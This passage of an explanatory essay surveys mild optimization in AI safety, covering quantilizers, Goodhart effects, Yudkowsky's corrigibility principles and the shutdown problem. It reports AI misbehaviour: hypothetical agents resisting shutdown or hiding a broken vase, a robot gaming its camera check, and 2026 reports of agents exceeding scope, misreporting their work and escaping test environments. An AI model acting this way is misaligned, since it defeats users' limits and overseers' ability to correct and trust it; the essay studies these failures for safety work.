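# Mild optimization in task-limited, guaranteed-safe and non-agentic AI proposals

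## What mild optimization is, and how to tell whether a safety argument needs it

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal only until the result is adequate, without searching for the best achievable result. The term comes from AI safety research, where it refers both to this desired property and to the open problem of building a system that has it. Taylor (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the aim as a system that spends only enough resources to reach its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability. Building one is difficult because designers have no settled way to measure how hard a system is optimizing, and so cannot simply reduce it.

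Giving an AI a small goal does not by itself limit how much it optimizes. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the usual example, in which an operator asks a general-purpose AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. Suppose the designers try to get this behaviour through the goal alone, with a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car earns nothing extra, but the system is never completely certain that the paint job succeeded, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. A spare car or a spare factory raises that chance a little. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected score.

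### Why a strong search finds bad extremes

The pink-car score is correct as far as it goes, but most scores are only stand-ins for what the designers care about. Goodhart's law applies to these stand-ins. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary plans contains a harmful trick that wrongly earns it a higher score than any harmless plan. A system that picks an ordinary plan at random has a 0.01% chance of picking a harmful one. If it instead draws 100 plans and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance is about 1%. With a million draws, a harmful plan is almost certain. Comparing more plans raises the risk even though the score and the pool of plans stay the same.

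*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language model training. Early in training, a high score from the reward model goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score tracks superficial features. *Embedded Agency* (2019) orders four forms of Goodhart's law roughly by how much optimization it takes for each to appear. Regressional Goodhart appears at the lowest levels, because picking the top scorer also selects for lucky errors in the score. Causal Goodhart comes next, when a system changes the measure without changing the thing it measures. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches situations so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds, and in adversarial Goodhart, it finds elements that actively exploit the measure. The ordering matters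 for safety testing because a score that is reliable under weak search may still fail under stronger search.

The effect of optimizing an imperfect score depends on its errors. Write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three regimes. In the benign regime, extreme values of $V$ are more common than extreme errors, and optimization stays useful. In the weak regime, further optimization achieves nothing, and in the strong regime it does damage. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't mean that every hard search ends badly, but designers seldom know which regime they are in.

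### Four ways to choose an action

Let $U(a)$ be the expected score of an action $a$, and let $\gamma$ be the base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that the designers treat as ordinary or trusted. It might give each action the probability that a human would take it.

A maximizer picks the option with the highest score it can find:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(a).$$

A satisficer accepts any option $a$ whose score $U(a)$ is at least a set threshold $t$. The rule permits mild behaviour but does not require it. Taylor's agenda describes a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, and that plan passes. Building a maximizer to do the job may also pass.

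A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, ranked by score:

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a human might paint a car in 1,000 equally likely ways, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ ranks them, keeps the best ten and picks one of those at random. If an action straddles the edge of the top fraction, it gets whatever probability brings the total to 1. With $q = 1$ the quantilizer imitates the base distribution $\gamma$, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability under $\gamma$. Jessica Taylor introduced the design while she was a research fellow at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

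A soft optimizer maximizes the score minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[U(a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \gamma), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \gamma) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)}.$$

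Where a solution exists, it has the form $\pi(a) \propto \gamma(a)\, e^{U(a)/\beta}$. The system stays near ordinary behaviour when $\beta$ is large and approaches a maximizer as $\beta$ shrinks. Developers already use this rule widely, since reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, commonly includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its pre-trained version.

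### The quantilizer bound

The case for quantilizers rests on a short proof. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does and that the score leaves out. Nobody needs to know what $c$ is. By construction a quantilizer never makes any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so $Q_q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every $a$. Multiply both sides by $c(a)$ and add up over all actions:

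$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the expected cost under the base distribution. Let $c$ be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and suppose ordinary behaviour leads to catastrophe with probability 0.0001. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ then causes one with probability at most $0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$. The probability is that high only if every catastrophic action is in the top 1%, as with the harmful trick above. The bound falls to 0.001 with $q = 0.1$ and rises to 1 with $q = 0.0001$, at which point it gives no assurance.

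The proof doesn't use the score $U$, so the ceiling holds however wrong the score is, even if it was designed to do the most harm. The score affects only how useful the quantilizer is. Among all methods that make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score, because it raises the probabilities of the best actions to that limit and gives the rest zero probability.

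Drawing $n$ actions and keeping the best obeys nearly the same rule, because no action can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was. A KL penalty has no such cap, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can matter when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ under the base distribution is $1/x^2$, and a policy makes scores above one million happen once in 10,000 tries. Its average score rises by more than 100, but the KL divergence is below 0.002 because the policy changes so few cases. Those outcomes are now 100 million times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could have made them at most 100 times as likely.

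If those scores come from error, the policy looks excellent but is no better than the base model. Kwa and colleagues also showed that a KL penalty does work when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. They tested two open reward models, both small by current standards, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. However, they expect that errors and true value are not independent in practice. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-$n$ sampling avoids the severe version of the failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

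One weak point of the quantilizer bound is its assumption about the base distribution. Taylor's agenda identifies this as the main problem: a random action from the top 1% of the distribution should probably solve the task, and a random action from the whole distribution should be safe. These requirements conflict when the task is hard. If an action from the base distribution solves the task one time in a billion, then $q$ has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to succeed reliably, and the bound then allows up to a billion times the expected harm of the base distribution. The guarantee is useful only where actions from the base distribution succeed far more often than they cause serious harm.

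The other assumption is that the part of value missing from the score can only hurt. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) found that if the missing part can be hugely good or hugely bad, only pure imitation retains a guarantee. The good and bad effects may cancel out under ordinary behaviour, but a quantilizer may keep the bad actions and drop the good ones.

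Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad scores, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximize the bad score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better each time. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did clearly better only in the hopping task, and only at $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse in the other two, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is stronger than the results support. The theoretical guarantee applied only to a pinball game, one of the two tasks where imitation did better. Because these were toy tasks and the quantilizers were learned approximations, the results are only weak evidence against the theorem. They do suggest that a design can keep harm within a limit without being very useful.

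### Low impact and limited computing power

Mild optimization is different from low impact, the property of causing few side effects. An AI whose score penalizes side effects could still be a maximizer, working as hard as it could to drive the penalty towards zero. Taylor's agenda describes a system asked to build a house while changing the world as little as possible. A family living in the house counts as a change, so the system may get a better score by building the house and keeping the family out. Conversely, Arbital notes that a mild optimizer with no concern for side effects might choose a low-effort plan that happens to fill the galaxies with pink cars. The two properties therefore complement each other, and mildness also helps when the impact measure is flawed, since a weaker search is less likely to find the flaw.

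Limited computing power gives a cheap imitation of mildness. A chess program with a shallow search depth plays gently, and many AI systems, as the agenda noted in 2016, optimize mildly only because they lack the resources to do otherwise. That kind of mildness lasts until someone supplies a bigger computer or the system acquires one. The limit on a quantilizer, by contrast, sits in the rule for choosing, so more computing power gives a better estimate of which actions belong in the top fraction and leaves $q$ where it was. (Whether the rule survives repetition, or a system that can rewrite itself, is a separate difficulty.)

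Limiting an agent's capability can still support a safety argument, if the limit holds. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) modelled an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed, imperfect score over outcomes. They gave conditions under which such an agent causes catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In their example, a coding agent for an electricity grid that acts at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, so it could do little damage. Within their model, avoiding catastrophe with such a score requires constraining capability, and the right amount of constraint also yields valuable outcomes. The result applies to scores that depend on outcomes alone, not to training that judges the actions themselves, such as imitation of humans.

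### The proposals and the test

Three families of proposals use mild optimization or something close to it. In the task-limited family, a general AI does one bounded job at a time and then stops, as in the task-directed AGI described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Mild optimization appears in this family's lists of principles for corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction or shutdown by its operators and doesn't work against it.

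The open agency architecture and the wider work on guaranteed-safe AI rely on an explicit mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable. A program checks the AI's plans against them. These proposals limit optimization by capping scores, setting deadlines or choosing at random among plans that passed the check.

The "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues explains and predicts but has no goals of its own in the world. It samples explanations in proportion to their probability, whereas a maximizer would choose the highest-scoring one.

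The same test applies to each: whether the safety argument still holds without the limit on optimization, with everything else unchanged. Removing the limit means letting $q$ or $\beta$ go to zero, lifting the cap on the score, or replacing a random choice with the top-ranked one. If the argument fails, the limit is essential. This is true of Taylor's bound, since $1/q$ goes to infinity as $q$ goes to zero and the proof relies on no other safeguard. If the argument holds and the limit only adds protection, the limit is supporting. In the third case, something else has replaced the limit. For example, if a checker rejects every plan that touches anything except the one car, the safety argument rests on the checker, however hard the system searches among the remaining plans.

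Keeping everything else is a stricter condition than it sounds, because a hard search puts more strain on every other part. A checker with one small hole may be adequate when the system proposes ten ordinary plans, but useless once the system has searched a billion for the highest score. The condition is met only if the other safeguards hold against the full search. Judging a limit to be supporting also doesn't make it dispensable in practice. Arbital advises making each part safe on its own, then assuming that it contains a flaw anyway and designing the rest to cope.

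## Adequate solutions to limited tasks: Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI and his list of principles

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed task-directed AGI as something that might be easier to make safe than an AI acting on its own initiative, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "sovereign". A sovereign pursues long-term goals without waiting for orders, so its designers have to give it a nearly complete account of what people value. Bostrom's "genie" instead carries out one order after another. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, each order is also limited, so that the AI can finish it with bounded effort and resources. Yudkowsky wrote that this approach might bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

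### Why limit the task

Limited orders make the designers' job easier. Explaining to an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm would be hard, but probably easier than explaining everything that people value. The AI can also ask its users questions before and during the job. It needs only enough power for that job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Yudkowsky summed up the approach in *Limited AGI* as "don't run the search". Designers avoid a dangerous computation, which is easier than guaranteeing that it returns the right answer.

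Limiting the AI's power is harder than it looks. More resources and better reasoning help with almost any goal, so the AI has a reason to acquire them even for a small task. The AI may also develop an ability that its designers left out, because a system can often derive it from more general ones. And the users control a very powerful tool for as long as they give the orders, which creates a temptation that Yudkowsky counts as the proposal's obvious disadvantage.

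Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments on the same Arbital entry that the limit adds little safety and is a large handicap. He suggested that any genie that is safe with people in the loop could consult them only occasionally, and otherwise predict what they would have said and act on that. The new system should fail catastrophically only if its predictions are wrong or the original genie was already unsafe, and it would not need a person for every medium-term decision.

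Yudkowsky answered that getting an AI to make a burrito cautiously, with few side effects, is probably much easier than getting it to predict human judgment across the board. He also worried that an AI searching hard for plans people would approve may correctly predict a "yes" to a plan that kills them, because the search has found an extreme case that they would approve by mistake. Neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky's worry is relevant to mild optimization because a strong enough search can exploit even perfect predictions of approval when they are used as a score.

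### What a small task leaves open

The standard example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, Mickey gives the broom a goal that looks thoroughly limited:

$$U(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1 pm in outcome } o, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

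The task involves one cauldron and one deadline, and no outcome scores above 1, but the broom still floods the workshop. Like the AI that keeps painting in the pink-car example, it can never be certain that it has succeeded, because its camera might be faulty. In his 2017 talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, added that the cauldron might leak, or that "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The broom therefore always has a reason to fetch another bucket if it can.

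Arbital's repair is to accept any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95, so that adding another bucket has no further benefit. Yudkowsky thought this goal was task-like, as far as anyone knew. Like any satisficer, though, the broom could still pick an extreme plan, such as one that fills the cauldron by 1 pm and destroys the world at 2 pm. The threshold also applies only to the top-level goal. Soares pointed out that a system with a limited overall task may contain a subprocess that tries to improve its memory use without limit, in which case the limit on the overall task may not matter.

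Mild optimization was meant to address problems that the threshold leaves unsolved. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes it as part of getting an AI to "just" paint the cars pink, and sets two conditions. A mild optimizer should not search so hard that it finds every loophole in the designers' definition of low impact. It should also remain mild, and so should not approve of building another system that optimizes harder. The second condition raises problems of delegation and self-modification that Yudkowsky considered central but did not solve.

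MIRI made mild optimization a research topic in its 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Jessica Taylor wrote with Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. Mild optimization was the seventh of eight problems, and MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on the eight together. It hoped that a system with several of the desired properties would justify much more confidence than a system with only one, and that if some problems proved unsolvable, work on the others would serve as a hedge.

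The agenda offered starting points for mild optimization, but no design that Taylor and her co-authors considered adequate. They suggested building Atari-like games with exploitable bugs, then looking for methods that score well without using the bugs. They also noted that the problem would become much simpler if researchers could remove an AI's incentive to modify itself or to borrow outside computing power. Designers could then reduce the AI's capability until its results were just good enough, without worrying that it would increase its own capability again.

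### The 2022 list

Yudkowsky's fullest statement of how these ideas fit together is in an online novel he was co-writing in 2022, which has a character from dath ilan, an invented civilization far ahead of ours in AI theory. Before publishing the novel's list of corrigibility principles, he challenged readers in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* to write a better one. He wrote his own in an afternoon, in about 2,000 words. By his account, he had come up with every principle of this kind except quantilization and myopia. Christiano replied that a list of properties was the wrong level at which to think about corrigibility, and others offered lists of their own.

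In this list, "corrigibility" covers more than accepting correction and shutdown. The sixteen principles describe a bounded system that carries out one task, or one kind of task, without destroying the world. Five of them limit how the system searches, what it counts as worth considering, and who checks the answer. Dath ilan's experts don't think anyone should build such a system as a precaution. They have worked out the theory so that somebody could build one quickly in an emergency, and they assume the result would be imperfect.

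**Taskishness** means that the task has bounds in space, in time, and in the knowledge and effort it requires. The same rule holds for every subtask. A programmer would say that the system has no "while" loops, which run until some condition is met, only "for" loops, which run a set number of times. It looks for ten members of a category, never for all of them. It thinks until it has a strategy or until five minutes have passed, whichever comes first. (Five minutes on a faster computer covers more plans, so a limit on the number of plans would be sturdier than a limit on time.)

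**Mild optimization** is the rule that every part of the system looks for an adequate solution to a problem whose model it has learned, and stops when it has one. No part looks for the best solution, even if that solution would be small and easy to find. Yudkowsky's reason differs a little from the usual worry about a faulty score. A hard search ends at an extreme solution, which pushes many other quantities to extremes as well, where things tend to break. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Soares quotes, similarly pointed out that if a goal depends on only some variables, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, including any that people care about. For example, a broom that fills the cauldron as fast as possible will run the water at the highest pressure the pipe can stand, even though "full" means exactly what Mickey thinks it means.

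The one exemption is that the system may look for the best solution inside a small formal space that the designers knew when they wrote the program. Suppose the broom has to visit five wells, and the designers have typed in the distances between them. There are 120 possible orders. Picking the shortest is harmless, because the designers could have checked all 120 themselves and none of them is strange. If the broom had learned the distances from its camera, the exemption would not apply, because the shortest route might exist only through a mistake in the map, such as a path through a wall. The wording is deliberately strict because a formal model can still be too large for anybody to know what its best solution looks like, and even a small one can omit something important about the real workshop.

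**Bounded utilities and probabilities** keep rare events from dominating the system's choices. Its utilities run from 0 to 1, and its ordinary work should use most of that range, so that no disaster it imagines counts for vastly more than the bad outcomes it normally tries to avoid. Yudkowsky also suggests a probability floor of about one in a million. If a less probable event still seems important enough to affect the plan, the system should stop with an error.

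The bounded scores and the probability floor are both needed. Suppose a spill has a one-in-a-billion chance of flooding a town, and the broom scores a flood at minus a trillion and a full cauldron at plus 1. The expected loss from the flood is 1,000, which outweighs everything else in the plan. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the flood can change the expected score by at most one in a billion. It could then affect the choice only if the broom were comparing plans that differ by less than that, which is a sign that it is optimizing far too hard. The floor therefore serves as a warning that the system is not optimizing mildly. Its weakness is that it depends on how the system divides up the possibilities. In a fair lottery with ten million tickets, every result falls below the floor, although one of them is certain to happen.

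**Conservatism** means preferring ordinary solutions. If an ordinary banana will do, the system should not use one genetically engineered for the purpose. Learned concepts should be conservative too. Arbital's example is a category that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" fits, but "odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and lets in fewer strange cases. But a concept can also be too narrow to be useful. Taylor and her co-authors imagined an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and has such a narrow concept of a screwdriver that it can't make another.

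A commenter on the Arbital page about open subproblems relayed a real example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot, and then to produce what it recognized. The robot put the block where it looked to the cameras as though it was in the slot, when it was far away. The team apparently fixed this by giving the robot its joint positions, which improved the score but didn't change how the robot searched.

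Conservatism also affects which solutions the system finds first, which mild optimization does not. Suppose that the system draws plans at random from a trusted base distribution $\gamma$ of ordinary plans and stops at the first adequate one. If a fraction $p$ of ordinary plans is adequate, the quantilizer bound applies with $p$ in place of $q$. For example, if one ordinary plan in 50 fills the cauldron, the broom's expected harm is at most 50 times that of ordinary behaviour. Yudkowsky doesn't claim any such bound, and it no longer holds if a clever planner generates the candidates, so much of the safety of stopping early depends on where the plans come from.

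**Separate questioners** check the plans. One component might find a plan for the next day, and another might check whether that plan has effects over the next year. The questioner's yes-or-no answer is used only to raise a warning. Yudkowsky allows the questioner to think somewhat harder than the plan-finder and to look further ahead, because nothing it does shapes the plan. This requires that the plan-finder not use the answers. Suppose the questioner misses one harmful plan in 1,000. If the finder submits a single harmful plan, the chance that it gets through is 0.1%. If the finder resubmits variations until one passes, and the misses are independent, the chance after 1,000 attempts is about 63%. Keeping the two apart therefore also limits optimization, by restricting how hard the system can search for plans that get past its own checker.

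The other eleven principles are shorter or less closely connected with the strength of the search:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unpersonhood | The system has no conscious experience. Yudkowsky's reason is moral, and has nothing to do with safety. |
| Low impact | It looks for a solution with few effects beyond those that almost any ordinary way of doing the task would have. |
| Myopia | It works in short stages, perhaps with a separate copy of the system for each, and no copy looks past the end of its own stage. |
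| Conceptual legibility | It thinks in concepts that its operators can describe briefly, so that they can read its reasoning directly. |
| Operator-looping | People do any vital piece of thinking that they can do without making the system uselessly slow. |
| Whitelisting | Its boundaries list what is allowed and exclude everything else. |
| Shutdownability | Operators can switch it off, and the machines and plans it makes have off-switches too. |
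| Behaviorism | It does not model other minds in accurate detail. |
| Design-space separation | It does not contain a full account of human values, because a flipped sign or successful blackmail could turn it towards the worst outcome. |
| Domaining | It learns only what the task needs and mostly keeps different subjects apart. |
| Hard problem of corrigibility | It understands why its operators want these properties and supplies the ones they forgot. Dath ilan's experts would not attempt this in a hurry. |

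### Filling the cauldron with one principle missing

A broom that follows every principle on the list should fetch water from the usual well in an ordinary bucket, judge that the cauldron is very probably full, and stop. Removing the principles one at a time shows which ones mild optimization could replace.

Without mild optimization, the workshop probably stays dry, because several other principles guard against the famous flood. The task still treats a 99.9% chance of success as just as good as 99.99%, and the impact penalty still counts a flood against the plan. If both fail, the probability floor remains. Suppose the chance that the cauldron isn't full starts at one in 1,000 and each extra bucket halves it. After ten buckets it is below one in a million, and a broom that would still act on so small a chance stops with an error.

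Without mild optimization, the broom takes those other principles to extremes. It looks for the plan with the lowest possible impact. A full cauldron has more impact if Mickey notices it, so keeping him out of the room would improve the plan's score. The broom also looks for the most ordinary bucket there is, which may be peculiar in some other way. Yudkowsky seems to have foreseen this, because he wrote some mildness into several of the other principles. The system should choose an unsurprising solution but not the *least* surprising one, and its concepts should have reasonably short descriptions, not the shortest possible. He also warned that an AI that reduces its impact as far as it can might try to freeze the universe. Removing mild optimization consistently means deleting these qualifications too, which would leave the system optimizing at full strength over most of the list.

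Mickey might give the broom a goal that isn't taskish, such as "keep the cauldron full" with no time limit. Mild optimization doesn't help much here, because an adequate plan for an endless job has to last. Even a broom that isn't trying especially hard may install a permanent water supply and guard it against anyone who wants to empty the cauldron.

Suppose the broom optimizes mildly but its utilities are unbounded, and it assigns a utility of minus a trillion to a flood with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The expected loss from the flood outweighs the benefit of any simple plan with a bucket, so no such plan is adequate. The broom rejects ordinary plans until it finds one that protects the town, perhaps by damming the river. Stopping at the first adequate plan therefore doesn't make the broom safe if its standard of adequacy is absurd.

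Without low impact, the first adequate plan may be easy but destructive. Arbital's example is a self-replicating robot that fills the cauldron and then floods inhabited areas. A less extreme example would be diverting a stream through the workshop. Conservatism would probably rule out the robot, since a bucket is available, but it might allow the diversion in a town where people routinely divert streams. Without conservatism, low impact would have to rule out the robot, and the designers would be relying on an impact measure that nobody yet knows how to specify.

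Without separate questioners, a planner that considers effects only until 1 pm can leave the tap running all night. The low-impact principle should rule this out, but the myopic planner doesn't consider what happens that night. Mild optimization doesn't prevent this either, because leaving the tap running takes the least effort.

A mild broom may still resist shutdown. Suppose it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, and there is a 10% chance that Mickey will press the off-switch before the cauldron is full. A plan that leaves the switch alone then has at most a 90% chance of success. Every adequate plan therefore interferes with Mickey or the switch, and the broom takes the first one it finds. A maximizer would have a reason to interfere however small the chance of shutdown, so the threshold does help when shutdown is unlikely. It fails when the operators are worried enough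 to make shutdown more likely.

Dath ilan's experts consider the off-switch a solved problem. In our world, Soares reported in 2017 that nobody had found a way to meet three conditions together: operators can change the system's goal from working to being suspended, the system has no incentive to control which goal is active, and it has an incentive to keep the switch working. One attempt gives both goals the same expected score, so the system doesn't tamper with the switch. But it behaves as though nobody will ever use the switch, and will accept a software update that deletes it from its code.

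The cauldron example doesn't test every principle on the list. Some, such as behaviorism and design-space separation, defend against blackmail and manipulation by minds that the system models, and a system filling a cauldron has little reason to model other minds.

### Whether current agents stay within their tasks

Companies now sell AI agents that work through long tasks by themselves, and some of the evidence on how well the agents keep to those tasks comes from the companies' own tests. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI calls the first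 problem "scope authorization", meaning whether a model stays within the limits its user has set.

The model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent inside its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work.

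This is only indirect evidence about mild optimization, which limits effort, whereas scope authorization concerns permission. An agent that stops at the first adequate result can still exceed its scope if the easiest way to get that result is through a server it has no right to use. But the two are connected, because an agent that persists when ordinary plans fail will try less ordinary ones, some of them outside its authority. An agent with Yudkowsky's five-minute limit would report failure, which customers might well call lazy. The press accounts give no rates, and one model that got better at persistence and worse at scope doesn't prove that the first change caused the second. Jain's remark does suggest that OpenAI sees a conflict between persistence and staying within scope.

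Digital Trends reports a similar case in which OpenAI agents, trying to complete a limited assignment in a cybersecurity evaluation, escaped the test environment, compromised external accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mint, on 20 September 2026 a different OpenAI model that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours later. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulation.

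All of this evidence comes from tests and training, so it is weak evidence of how often agents exceed their scope in everyday use. But it counts against the idea that a bounded assignment is enough to bound what an agent does. Soares made the same point with his cauldron example in 2017, when no system could have demonstrated the problem on this scale.

### Verdict on the task-directed proposal

Mild optimization is essential to the safety argument for task-directed AGI because nearly every other principle relies on something learned or roughly specified, such as a measure of impact or a sense of what counts as ordinary, and a hard search would find the flaws in it. The flooded workshop is not the reason, since a threshold, an impact penalty or the probability floor could prevent it.

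The argument fails without mild optimization, even if every other principle is kept. Yudkowsky's list is for people building something limited and imperfect in a hurry, and they would not have a perfect impact measure. With such a measure, mild optimization would play only a supporting role, and Yudkowsky agrees that designers should aim for one.

Mild optimization is also far from sufficient. It doesn't keep the broom safe if the task is endless, the standard of adequacy is distorted, an easy plan is destructive, or the broom is likely to be shut down. Yudkowsky gives no general way to decide what counts as adequate, or to stop a mild system from handing the job to one that isn't mild. A quantilizer has a numerical limit on how much worse than ordinary behaviour it can be. Yudkowsky's list provides no such limit unless the candidate plans come from a trusted distribution, which the list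 doesn't require.

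## Other accounts of corrigibility, with and without a limit on optimization

Yudkowsky's 2022 list makes mild optimization part of corrigibility, but the paper that introduced corrigibility to AI safety did not. In that 2015 paper, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky himself set four requirements, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates. A corrigible system

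- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

None of these four conditions limits how hard the system searches. A system could meet them all and still cover every planet it could reach with pink cars, as long as it stopped when told to.

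The formal version of the problem even requires maximizing. The 2015 paper considers an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions, one for its normal work and one that rewards shutting down. It looks for a way to combine them that meets five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no reason to prevent the pressing, have no reason to cause it, build successors only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise maximize its normal utility function. The paper offers no solution that meets all five. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that provably do, along with a case in which such an agent is still less corrigible than people would like.

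*Corrigibility* (2015) aims to remove a system's reasons for resisting shutdown, and argues that it is unwise to build a system that would resist if it could. Mild optimization would not have achieved this aim, because the mild broom still has a reason to resist when shutdown is likely.

### The answers to Yudkowsky's challenge

Several of the lists that readers posted in answer to Yudkowsky included some form of mildness. The alignment researcher John Wentworth built his list on failing early and informatively. If there is any potential problem, the system should raise an error, shut down and explain as clearly as possible what went wrong. It should also keep its effects, reasoning and optimization inside a small region of space and time that contains neither its users nor its own hardware. Wentworth lists mildness under understandability. Plans should involve no more optimization than the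 task needs, and he suggests quantilizing to achieve this.

Wentworth warned that his principles were meant for designers, and that some would be dangerous as goals for the system itself. Mildness could be dangerous as a goal because a system trying to use as little optimization as possible might search very hard for the plan that uses the least.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote his list in about 40 minutes. He grouped satisficing and myopia with a third limit, a penalty for every bit the system flips while it reasons. The penalty starts very small and rises steeply, so it soon outweighs the gain from further thinking. An advantage over satisficing is that the designers don't have to say what counts as adequate. But the system would still be maximizing, and it would have a reason to do its thinking on another machine where its bit flips aren't counted. Kulveit also proposed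 penalties for acquiring resources, hidden tripwires, and a final goal of ceasing to exist, with finishing the task as the easiest way to achieve it. Other commenters listed "non-maximizing" as a basic requirement or proposed capping the points for a task and penalizing time before shutdown, which resembles the shutdown timer in the open agency architecture.

Christiano objected to lists because entries such as "shuts down when asked" only describe a corrigible system, whereas designers need to know which features of its training or operation would make it corrigible. In his example, an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It can tell the owner, clean up without a word, make a weak attempt to hide the evidence, or buy a replica and maintain an elaborate lie. The owner would rate each of the first three responses lower than the one before, but would rate the fourth highest because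 they would never find out. Christiano concluded that badly rated behaviour separates two groups of highly rated behaviour, one corrigible and one not, and he considered this gap more useful than any list.

One reply restated the lists in Christiano's terms, defining a principle as something designers can add to make the corrigible group harder to leave, to make the incorrigible group harder to reach or less deadly, or to block easy routes between them. Low impact qualifies because an elaborate cover-up usually requires large changes to the world, but "does not hypnotize its operators" does not, because it only describes the result. Others doubted that the two groups would stay separate among the huge variety of real plans, and Christiano conceded that he could not define a space of behaviours in which they are strictly disconnected.

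Mild optimization also counts as a principle on this reading. Suppose the owner's ratings for the four responses are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 1. A maximizer buys the replica. A system owns up if it considers ordinary responses first and accepts any response rated above 0.85. But the replica also passes this threshold, so a system that considered it first would buy it.

### Harms's single target

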